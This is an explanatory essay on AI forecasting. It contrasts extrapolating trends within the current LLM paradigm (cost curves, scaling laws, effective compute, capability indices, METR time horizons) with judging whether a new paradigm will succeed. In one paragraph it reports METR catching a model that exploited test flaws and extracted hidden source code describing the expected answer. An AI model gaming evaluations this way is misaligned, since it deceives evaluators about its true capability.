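# Forecasting whether a new AI paradigm will work, compared with extrapolating an existing one

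## What are the two forecasting questions, and what counts as a paradigm?

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and by when. The leading kind of system today is the large language model (LLM), which learns from enormous amounts of text and underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. A forecaster may want to know how well the best LLM will score on some test next year, or whether a rival design that so far does much worse than LLMs, or has only been proposed, will ever match them. These two questions look alike but call for different evidence.

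The pace question is how fast an approach that already works will improve, for example what it will score on a test next year. A forecaster can start from past scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that was mostly drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, collects results from several tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, OpenAI's o1 model scored roughly 8 percent, and Google's later Gemini 3 Pro scored 37 percent. With enough scores like these, a forecaster can draw a curve, extend it by a year, and estimate the likely error from how far off earlier curves were.

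The rival design raises the success question, which is whether and when an approach that has not yet worked will work. This question has no curve to extend. In the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode* (2022), the computer scientist Sasha Rush described a bet with Jonathan Frankle of Harvard on whether the transformer, the network design inside LLMs, would still dominate the field on 1 January 2027. Rush bet that it would not. He had been working with S4, a model with a very different structure that did well on some tasks, but he already expected to lose. Teams that train very large models have to plan years ahead, so they avoid big changes, and once chip makers build hardware around the transformer, alternatives become even harder to try. Rush called it a bet on the sociology of science as much as on language processing. That description is fair, since a new design can work well in a small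 laboratory and still lose to the transformer because nobody pays to build a large version.

On Metaculus, 19 forecasters considered nearly the same question in *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024). They put the chance that transformers will still lead at the question's deadline at 98 percent. Much of that confidence probably comes from the deadline being close, since an established design is unlikely to be overtaken in a short time. The 98 percent is therefore of little use for forecasting whether anything will *ever* overtake the transformer.

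### Paradigms, evolutions and shifts

Success questions have the highest stakes when the rival would replace the whole way of building AI. People describe a change that large using the word "paradigm", borrowed from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In 1962 Kuhn described long periods of "normal science", in which researchers solve puzzles within a framework they do not question. Results that do not fit accumulate, and eventually a revolution replaces the framework with a new one. Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, described a research programme as a hard core of ideas that its followers will not give up, surrounded by a protective belt of ideas that they revise freely.

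A paradigm in AI is a shared way of building systems (an architecture, a training method and a source of data) within which researchers make improvements. Kuhn's idea of a paradigm fits AI only loosely, because he was writing about theories of the world, whereas engineers can drop a way of building systems just because another performs better. Lakatos's core and belt carry over quite well. An evolution of the paradigm adds or repairs something while keeping the core, whereas a paradigm shift replaces the core.

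*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, makes a similar distinction and describes the current paradigm. The paradigm starts with a transformer, a type of neural network that weighs every piece of a text against every other piece. A neural network is a web of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths. In pretraining, developers have the network predict the next piece of text over a huge body of human-made data, and adjust the connections to reduce its errors. They then tune the result in several stages, partly with examples of instructions carried out well and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure makes rewarded behavior more likely. After that, the connection strengths stay fixed. When a user asks a question, the model can use extra computation before it answers, by writing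 out intermediate reasoning or sampling several attempts, and it can look up documents and run other software.

Genewein and colleagues count additions that large groups of researchers are already pursuing on the biggest models as evolutions of this paradigm. These additions are near-unlimited working memory, learning that continues after release, and more reliable decision-making by models that act in an environment. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as completely new architectures or training procedures. Their examples include networks that communicate in spikes as biological neurons do, analog computing, and pretraining by reinforcement learning instead of by prediction. They expect shifts to come mostly after researchers reach the limits of the present approach.

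### Earlier paradigms

AI has changed its methods before. Scott Alexander dates the main discoveries that led to LLMs in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, covers the older history.

| Period | Approach | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | Perceptron | Frank Rosenblatt's brain-inspired algorithm adjusts the connections between simple units with experience |
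| 1970s and 1980s | Hand-coded expert systems | Programmers question specialists, for example doctors who diagnose infections, and write down their knowledge as if-then rules |
| From about 2010 | Deep learning | Many stacked layers of perceptron-like units learn from large amounts of data |
| 2017 | Transformer | A new network design, which developers then improve mainly by making it larger |
| 2024 | Reasoning models | LLMs write out a chain of thought and use more computation before answering |

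A paradigm in the table can return after being replaced. Hand-coded rules had pushed the perceptron's approach aside by 1971, but a much larger version of that approach later became dominant. The New York Times had described the early perceptron as the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk, see and write. An observer in 1971 had good grounds to call this nonsense, but would have been wrong to conclude that learning networks were finished. Both judgements answered a success question, and the perceptron's record up to that point was a poor guide to the answer.

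### Where one paradigm ends

The last row of the table is the contentious one. Alexander lists reasoning before answering among his landmark discoveries, alongside the transformer. Genewein and colleagues put it inside the current paradigm. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI quoted in Transformer, divides recent history into an "age of research" from 2012 to 2020 and an "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025, so the reasoning models of 2024 do not begin a new period. If the paradigm's core is a transformer pretrained on human-made data, reasoning models are an evolution of it, because they keep that core and add further training and more time to work.

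Whether reasoning models count as a new paradigm affects how we judge past forecasts. Suppose a critic said in 2023 that LLMs would need a new paradigm before they could solve hard mathematical problems. The critic may have been right if reasoning models were a new paradigm, but was wrong if they were an evolution of the existing one. Or suppose somebody fitted a curve to scores from before 2024 and it held up afterwards. If reasoning models were a new paradigm, the trend survived the change, which would be encouraging for anyone who wants to extrapolate through the next one. If they weren't, the curve's success is no evidence that trends survive such changes.

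Even careful authors have trouble consistently separating paradigm shifts from evolutions of the current paradigm. Genewein and colleagues discuss S4 among the evolutions because it could remove a bottleneck in how transformers handle long texts, yet S4 led Rush to bet against the transformer. They also introduce that group of changes as a "critical shift", a few paragraphs after distinguishing shifts from evolutions. They place world models, which are internal representations of how an environment behaves, in both categories, with explicit ones as a possible paradigm shift and the integration of robust ones as a way to evolve today's systems. Reinforcement learning is also hard to classify, because it belongs to the current paradigm as a tuning step but would be a shift if it replaced pretraining. Genewein and colleagues report that the later training stages, which often consist of artificial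 reinforcement learning tasks, have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the computation they use, so the change from tuning step to replacement may be gradual and have no clear date.

A case from December 2026 shows why it can be hard to decide what counts as a new paradigm. According to Mynavi News' *富士通がAIアーキテクチャ「Fujitsu Kozuchi PHOTON」開発、精度を維持しながら推論性能は約10倍* (2026), Fujitsu has developed an architecture called PHOTON that processes text as a hierarchy of meaningful chunks, and a method for converting existing transformer models into it. Fujitsu converted two models, with 118 and 594 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). It reports that they ran 11.4 and 9.3 times faster, at about the same accuracy, on texts of about a million tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides text. These are the company's own measurements. Even if they hold up, the case is hard to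 classify, because a new architecture is a standard example of a paradigm shift, but the converted models inherit what they know from ordinary transformer training. Fujitsu also trained a 35-billion-parameter PHOTON model from scratch, which avoids that inheritance, but the model presumably still resembles a transformer.

Rush had the same difficulty with his bet. He and Frankle, both specialists, had agreed on a date and a stake without settling what would count as winning. When the interviewer asked whether diffusion models, which generate an output by removing noise step by step, would count as something other than transformers, Rush was not sure, because a diffusion model can consist mostly of transformer blocks. He said he would have to ask Frankle.

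Alexander treats the question as one of degree. In Astral Codex Ten, he arranges AI systems like species on an evolutionary tree. Today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor, and they share a much older one with everything else that descends from the early layered networks. A sceptic who calls LLMs a dead end should then say how far back on the tree the field went wrong. Alexander reads Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as wanting to go back to the branch where LLMs began and stay within deep learning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine insights from deep learning with something else. This approach seems right to me, but a forecast also needs to specify which component would change, because "a new paradigm by 2035" is hard to score and "a leading model that does not use attention" or "a leading model whose developers did not pretrain it on human-made text"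 is much easier.

### AGI, ASI and four pathways

Forecasters also have to define their target. Genewein and colleagues use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues define it as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Forecasts depend heavily on the target. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues review, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for full automation of labour was 2116.

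Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans. Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in virtually every domain. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably do better, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. A program that is superhuman in one area, such as AlphaGo at the board game Go, does not qualify. A system at expert level in everything would fall between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

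They then describe four pathways from AGI to ASI. Developers could keep scaling up computation, models and data. Researchers could find a new paradigm. Large numbers of AGI systems could work together to achieve what none could achieve alone, much as people do in companies and universities. Or AI systems could speed up AI research, which would produce better AI systems, which would speed it up further. Several of these could happen at once, and one could advance another. For instance, automated researchers might find the new paradigm.

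Genewein and colleagues say that scaling is the only one of the four for which forecasters can fit a model to historical data, because it has a decade or more of fairly steady figures for computing power, investment and algorithmic efficiency. Recursive improvement has no historical precedent, and the behaviour of large groups of AI agents is poorly understood. The researchers call predicting true paradigm shifts and their effects "near impossible", and forecasts beyond such a shift "quite vacuous".

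This supports the contrast between the pace question and the success question, but the claim about scaling is weaker than it may sound. A fitted curve may not hold, and the paper lists the link from more computation to more capability as the main uncertainty on the scaling pathway. Every data point also comes from systems below AGI, so a curve from AGI to ASI lies entirely outside the data. There are a handful of past paradigm shifts to consider, but they are unlike one another, and whether anyone can derive a probability from them is a separate question.

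Most of the forecasting methods that Sarma and colleagues cover in their RAND review are for the step from today's systems to AGI, which comes before the step from AGI to ASI. The paradigm question also arises at this earlier step. They say that arguably the central disagreement in the field is whether scaling existing architectures will suffice for AGI or whether it will take fundamentally new approaches. Genewein and colleagues, however, report a relatively broad consensus that the current paradigm is insufficient for AGI as it stands. The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the scaling optimists in the RAND review allow for incremental improvements to the architecture, and Genewein and colleagues expect AGI to need additions such as continual learning, which they class as evolutions. People still disagree about whether such additions will be enough. If they are not,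 and a new paradigm has to come before AGI, the long record of scaling today's models will describe a superseded approach by the time anyone needs it to forecast the step to ASI.

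## Why can progress within an established approach be extrapolated?

While an approach stays in use, its past progress can be a good guide to its future progress, in AI and in many other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared the prices of three sources of energy. After adjusting for inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, while nuclear electricity in the United States has become two or three times more expensive since the early plants. The price of a solar module able to generate one watt in full sunlight fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Because such trends might suddenly reverse, Farmer and Lafond tested how well they could be extrapolated. They used a simple rule to forecast the costs of 53 technologies as if from earlier dates, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

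A steady trend usually has many small causes. Solar modules, for example, became cheaper through thinner wafers, better cells, larger factories and many other changes. Suppose that a year's progress comes from 100 independent improvements of equal expected size, and that the typical error in predicting each one is as large as the improvement itself. The errors partly cancel, so the typical error in the total is a tenth of the total. If the year's progress depends on a single improvement, the typical error is as large as the progress. With many improvements, the forecaster doesn't need to know which ones will arrive, only that they will keep arriving at about the usual rate. The errors stop cancelling when something holds back all the improvements at once, such as a recession or a shortage of silicon.

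Forecasters also need a measure that means the same thing over time. A kilowatt-hour of electricity was nearly the same product in 1960 and 2010, although making it cleaner and safer has added to its cost. Television sets changed much more over that period, so a flat price can hide a large improvement. Farmer and Lafond included both kinds of series in their data because excluding every questionable one would have left little to analyse. They expect that better units would make the forecasts more accurate.

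### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond work with y, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, because a cost that falls by the same percentage every year then follows a straight line. They assume that each year's value depends on the last:

y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + noise

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and it is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The noise is a random shock with an average of zero and a variance of K², so K is the typical size of a shock. For solar modules, the estimated drift is −0.10 and the estimated K is 0.15, so in an ordinary year the price might fall by 22 percent or rise by 5 percent.

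Most earlier researchers had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price and treated each year's deviation as temporary, assuming that the price would return to the line. In a random walk, next year's change starts from the current price, so shocks accumulate. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast prices more accurately on average, especially over short periods.

To forecast τ years ahead, they take the latest value and add τ times the estimated drift. The estimate is the average change over the last m years, which is just the difference between the last value and the first, divided by m. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive in each of the τ years, and their variances add up to τK². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it is an average of m past changes that contained shocks of their own. The variance of that average is K²/m. The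 forecaster repeats the mistake every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large, or τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With m = 10 and a horizon of 5 years, the bracket is 5 + 25/10 = 7.5. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 2.7K. At 10 years the bracket is 10 + 100/10 = 20, and the standard error is about 4.5K. The same calculation for shorter and longer records gives these values, as multiples of K:

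| Years of past changes (m) | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.8 |

A longer record hardly improves next year's forecast, where nearly all the error comes from the new shock, but it helps a great deal with a forecast 20 years ahead. The error from new shocks and the error from misestimating the drift are equal when the horizon is as long as the record, and beyond that the drift error dominates. Recording prices monthly instead of annually over the same period does not improve the estimate of the drift, because that estimate uses only the first and last values.

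Farmer and Lafond add two corrections. First, K also has to be estimated from the same few observations, so the errors follow a Student t distribution, which resembles the normal bell curve but makes large errors more common. Second, shocks tend to come in runs (autocorrelation). An unusually good year is often followed by another, so shocks cancel more slowly than they would if they were independent. With the level of autocorrelation that Farmer and Lafond choose, the standard errors for m = 10 rise from 2.7K to about 3.6K at 5 years and from 4.5K to about 5.9K at 10 years.

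### Testing the error bars on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested whether real errors follow the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data up to that date. For every technology and every possible starting year, they estimated the drift and K from the five most recent changes and forecast each later year in the series, up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated K so that they could pool errors from different technologies, such as beer and transistors.

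The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but without the correction for runs of good and bad years they were about twice as large as predicted. With the correction, the predicted and actual errors agreed well from 3 to 20 years ahead. At 1 and 2 years, the actual errors were higher than predicted but within the range expected from chance. A statistical test did not reject the Student distribution for the pooled errors. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

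The size of the correction is somewhat suspect because Farmer and Lafond set the autocorrelation parameter to 0.63 to make the predicted errors match the observed ones. When they averaged the values estimated from individual technologies, they got 0.25, and with that value the predicted distribution failed the test. Adjusting a single number could not easily produce a match at 20 horizons if errors grew in some other way, so the match in how errors grow with time is good evidence for the method. The match in their overall size is weaker evidence because the fitting partly guaranteed it.

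The researchers also lengthened the window of past data from 4 changes to 16, and the errors shrank roughly as expected if each technology keeps the same drift over time. Some of the series contain clear breaks in trend. The measured errors include these breaks, which were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in solar module prices, up to 2013, to forecast the price in 2030. At a drift of −0.10 per year, the logarithm of the price should fall by 1.7 over those 17 years, dividing the price by about 5.5. The standard error, corrected for autocorrelation, is about 1.03, or a factor of 2.8 in either direction. The size of the fall is therefore uncertain, but there is only a roughly 5 percent chance that the price would not fall at all, since the forecast would have to miss by at least 1.65 standard errors.

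Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. The transistor had a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24, whereas milk production in the United States had a drift of −0.02 and a K of 0.02. Across the 53 technologies, K was close to 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. If AI follows the same pattern, forecasts of its rapid progress should have wide error bars.

### Steady inputs

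The random walk contains nothing about why costs fall, and a trend over time may really be a trend in something else. One candidate is experience. Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture, relates cost to the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made. Each doubling of that total lowers the cost of a unit by the same percentage. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, put this into the form of a random walk and tested it on 51 of the 53 technologies:

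change in log cost = ω × change in log cumulative production + noise

The estimated ω for solar modules is −0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^−0.38, or about 0.77, a fall of 23 percent.

In the hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have. It still did only slightly better than the simple time trend, and mostly at the longest horizons, for which they had few forecasts. The two methods performed similarly because cumulative production grows at a nearly constant rate. Adding each year's output to the running total smooths out jumps in yearly production. For black-and-white televisions, the standard deviation of the growth rate was 0.37 for yearly production but only 0.09 for cumulative production.

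If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, Wright's law becomes the time trend, with a drift of ω times r. Solar modules fit this almost exactly. Their cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year, and multiplying that by their ω of −0.38 gives −0.121, the drift that Lafond and colleagues measured directly.

A forecaster can therefore ignore production and still do well as long as it keeps growing steadily. The choice between the two laws matters when growth changes. If experience itself lowers costs, they will fall more slowly once production levels off, whereas the time trend predicts that they will keep falling at the old rate. Data from a period of steady growth cannot show which law is right. Lafond and colleagues point out that causation may also run the other way, since lower prices raise demand, and they cite work on technologies whose costs kept falling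 exponentially although experience did not grow exponentially. A forecaster who extends a trend over time should at least ask which inputs have been growing along with it, and whether they can keep growing.

### Scaling laws and effective compute

In AI the most closely studied input is computing power, or compute. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data and the computation spent on training it. The error in question, the loss, measures how badly a language model predicts the next token of a text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss L falls as a power of training compute C when the developer also chooses a suitable model size:

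L(C) ≈ (C₀/C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant. The exponent is small, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11 percent, but the next tenfold increase lowers it by 11 percent again. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. A and B are constants, and the exponents were roughly 0.3. Making the model ten times larger therefore about halves the second term and leaves the third unchanged. Hoffmann's team concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

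Developers fit curves like these to small training runs to decide how to spend their budget on a large one. Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, though simple ones sometimes break down. The formulas also cover less of the training process than they did in 2022, because they describe pretraining and the later stages have grown. They contain no dates, so forecasting what models will be like in 2030 requires predicting how much compute developers will have by then. It also requires predicting how a lower loss will translate into ability at real tasks.

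The growth of compute is the easier part to predict. Genewein and colleagues split it into three factors. Improvements in hardware have raised the compute that a dollar buys by about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown by about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Algorithmic efficiency, the gain from better methods, has improved by about 3 times a year, so that each year a developer needs a third of the compute to reach the same performance. The product is effective compute:

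1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10 times a year. The third factor consists of ideas. Genewein and colleagues report that most of its gain comes from many incremental changes that accumulate, and less from a few breakthroughs such as the transformer. If so, errors in extrapolating it partly cancel, as they do for solar modules.

The product is still highly uncertain, and Genewein and colleagues warn that the true rate could be well above or below their estimate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) separately estimated algorithmic progress from capability scores that combine results on many tests. To measure how much capability rises with compute alone, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where the developers had used the same methods at different sizes. They attributed the rest of the improvement among leading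 models to better algorithms, and got a central estimate of 6 times a year. Their range runs from 1 to 50 because the three generations gave quite different results. Replacing the 3 with the ends of that range gives growth in effective compute of about 4 to nearly 190 times a year.

Errors in a growth rate also compound, for the same reason that Farmer and Lafond's second term grows with the square of the horizon. Over ten years, growth of 10 times a year multiplies the starting value by 10 billion, compared with about 280 million at 7 times a year and nearly 600 billion at 15 times a year.

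Growth in investment is the factor least likely to last. If yearly spending kept growing 2.5 times a year for another decade, it would be about 9,500 times higher and exceed the output of the world economy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, extended the trends in compute, power and data only to 2030 in its report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. Epoch judged that the bottlenecks it examined could probably be overcome.

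Genewein and colleagues also calculate that if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still make a fixed piece of AI work at least 4 times cheaper to run each year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars in compute today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. This forecast is almost purely about pace, because it covers only work that AI systems can already do.

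### One scale for many tests

Effective compute measures the inputs to AI systems. To extrapolate the systems' capabilities, a forecaster needs a long series of scores, which a single test rarely provides. A model from 2020 gets nothing right on a test of research mathematics, while a model from 2026 gets nearly everything right on the tests used in 2020. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this problem by putting many models and tests on one scale.

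Its central formula comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. The expected score of model m on test b is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two tests with the same difficulty of 145.4, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should get 39 percent on the first and 25 percent on the second. At 150, it should get 59 and 72 percent.

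The difficulties are estimated from the models' scores. If some models have scores on both an old test and a new one, those scores show how much harder the new one is, and they make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Ho and colleagues originally looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which starts from a wide range of possible values, narrows it with the data, and gives each model a range as well as a score. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150.

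Neither version uses release dates or compute in the fitting, so the method does not itself produce the fairly straight trend in the results. In a data insight on the index, Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. Fourteen points is rather less than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates a rate of about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly double the pace before then.

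A point on the index is harder to interpret than a dollar per watt. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and warns that equal gains on it need not mean equal gains in anything else people care about. A model's score can shift when new results come in, even if its own results have not changed. Developers can also train for the tests, which would make their models look more capable than they are. A single number also leaves out differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming test and worse on one involving images. Still, the formula predicted most scores well on tests that many models had taken, so there does seem to be something general for the index to measure.

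Ho and colleagues used their original scale to make what they call a naive forecast. The best models had improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Three more years at that rate would produce roughly three times the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They estimate that with training compute held fixed, better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units a year, so close to half of the trend depends on developers continuing to use more compute.

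The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in the slope, so it leaves out the error that new shocks will add. The record is also short. If the index behaves like Farmer and Lafond's random walk and only the two years since September 2024 count, the standard error five years ahead is about 4.2K, compared with 2.7K for a ten-year record. Nobody has hindcast dozens of similar series to measure K or test the formula on them. Extrapolating the index is reasonable, but its error bars are much less tested than those for solar modules.

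### Technologies that left no record

Even the well-tested error bars were tested only on technologies whose costs had fallen. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. This made sense for studying technologies that improve, but they applied the test to each complete series, and a forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies would pass. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost in their data rose by about 13 percent a year. In the 1960s many people would have expected it to become cheap soon. According to Farmer and Lafond, experts' forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

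The 66 technologies were already a selected group. Most of the data came from published studies of technologies whose costs had fallen with experience, and Lafond and colleagues warn that their own version of the dataset probably has a "strong sample bias". All 66, including the 13, were also products that people made and sold for years, because otherwise they would have no cost records. Fusion power, for example, has no price per kilowatt-hour, and a battery design that never left the laboratory has no cumulative production. Such technologies are missing from the data because they had not worked, or had not worked yet, so adding more years or better units to the other series would not fill the gap.

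Epoch AI similarly includes a model in the Epoch Capabilities Index only if at least four of its scores, adjusted to a common range, lie between 10 and 90 percent. The rule is sensible because scores near zero carry little information. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, a model 30 points below the test's difficulty should score about 0.2 percent, and one 20 points below about 1.5 percent. That 10-point difference is most of a year's progress at the current rate, but it would be hard to distinguish from noise. The index therefore excludes a new kind of AI system that fails nearly every test, whether it is a year from success or will never succeed.

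Farmer and Lafond's formula gives the likely size of the forecast error for a technology that is already improving. A forecaster who wants to know whether a rival to the transformer will ever work first needs a probability of success. The formula cannot provide one, because its inputs, μ, K and m, come from a record of past progress, which the rival does not have. Using the transformer's values instead would assume that the rival will succeed.

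## Where does extrapolation fail within a single approach?

Unlike untested rival approaches, today's LLMs have a record of progress that forecasters can extrapolate. But extrapolating involves choices, and two careful forecasters who start from the same scores can make predictions that differ by more than a year. Even if they agree on the curve, they may not know what later systems will be able to do.

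### Which years to fit

The best-known trend line in AI comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR gives each model a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes how it arrives at the figure. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to

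P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The horizon measures how hard a task is, and the model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person. Nor does it have even odds on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

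GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. In a January release that added longer tasks, METR (2026) estimated how quickly the horizon doubles, and the estimate depends on which models are included in the fit. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year) would take a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings.

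| Models in the fit | Doubling time | From 12 hours to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 25 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 16 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 11 months |

If we count from February 2026, a model with a one-month horizon would arrive in January 2027 using the doubling time from the shortest window, and in early 2028 using the one from the longest. The doubling times and the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 are not strictly comparable, because METR published the doubling times before it corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026 and settled on the 12-hour estimate afterwards.

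The starting point is uncertain too. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so it had too few failures for METR to put a tight upper limit on its ability. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks. The fast trend reaches a working month in about 4 months if it starts from 66 hours, while the slow trend takes about 33 months if it starts from 5 hours.

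Neither window is clearly better. In Farmer and Lafond's error formula, a longer record gives a better estimate of the drift, but only if the drift has stayed the same. If progress sped up in 2024, the year reasoning models arrived, the older scores describe a pace that no longer applies. The shorter window reflects such a change but contains few models, and its estimate depends more on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its original tasks with the larger set, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, while the estimate for the full series hardly changed.

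Part of the speed-up may come from how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's estimate for GPT-4o, from May 2024, is about 5 minutes, so the period since 2024 begins in this easier range. This cannot explain the whole speed-up, because the horizon still doubled about every 100 days between OpenAI's o1, which reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 12 hours.

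Models can also cheat on the tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such runs.

In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relying partly on other news reports, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from a 40-hour week to a working month in a little over seven months.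 The new task set contains much longer tasks than the old one, but METR mostly estimated how long they would take people, as it had already done for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set.

### What a point on the line means

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even a correct extrapolation leaves out what people most want to know, which is what real-world outcome each point on the line corresponds to. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. Their example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Researchers can project perplexity forward, but nobody knows which value corresponds to which level of skill at chess until they run the model.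 Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows which point on the line corresponds to an AI that could kill everyone, either.

A smooth improvement in prediction can produce an abrupt improvement in ability. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will finish 13 percent of such tasks. At 99 percent it will finish 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it will finish 90 percent. Scaling laws forecast only the average error over a huge body of text. To predict success on a particular task, a forecaster would need to know the number of steps, the error rate on those steps, and the model's chance of recovering from a mistake.

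The best reply is to plot something closer to what people care about. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave this as a reason for inventing the time horizon. Models were beating experts on exams but could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant, and METR thought they struggled more with stringing actions together than with single steps. A horizon of 12 hours at least describes a kind of work. Time horizons also put easy and hard tests on one scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that this lets forecasters make predictions about systems too capable for existing tests to measure.

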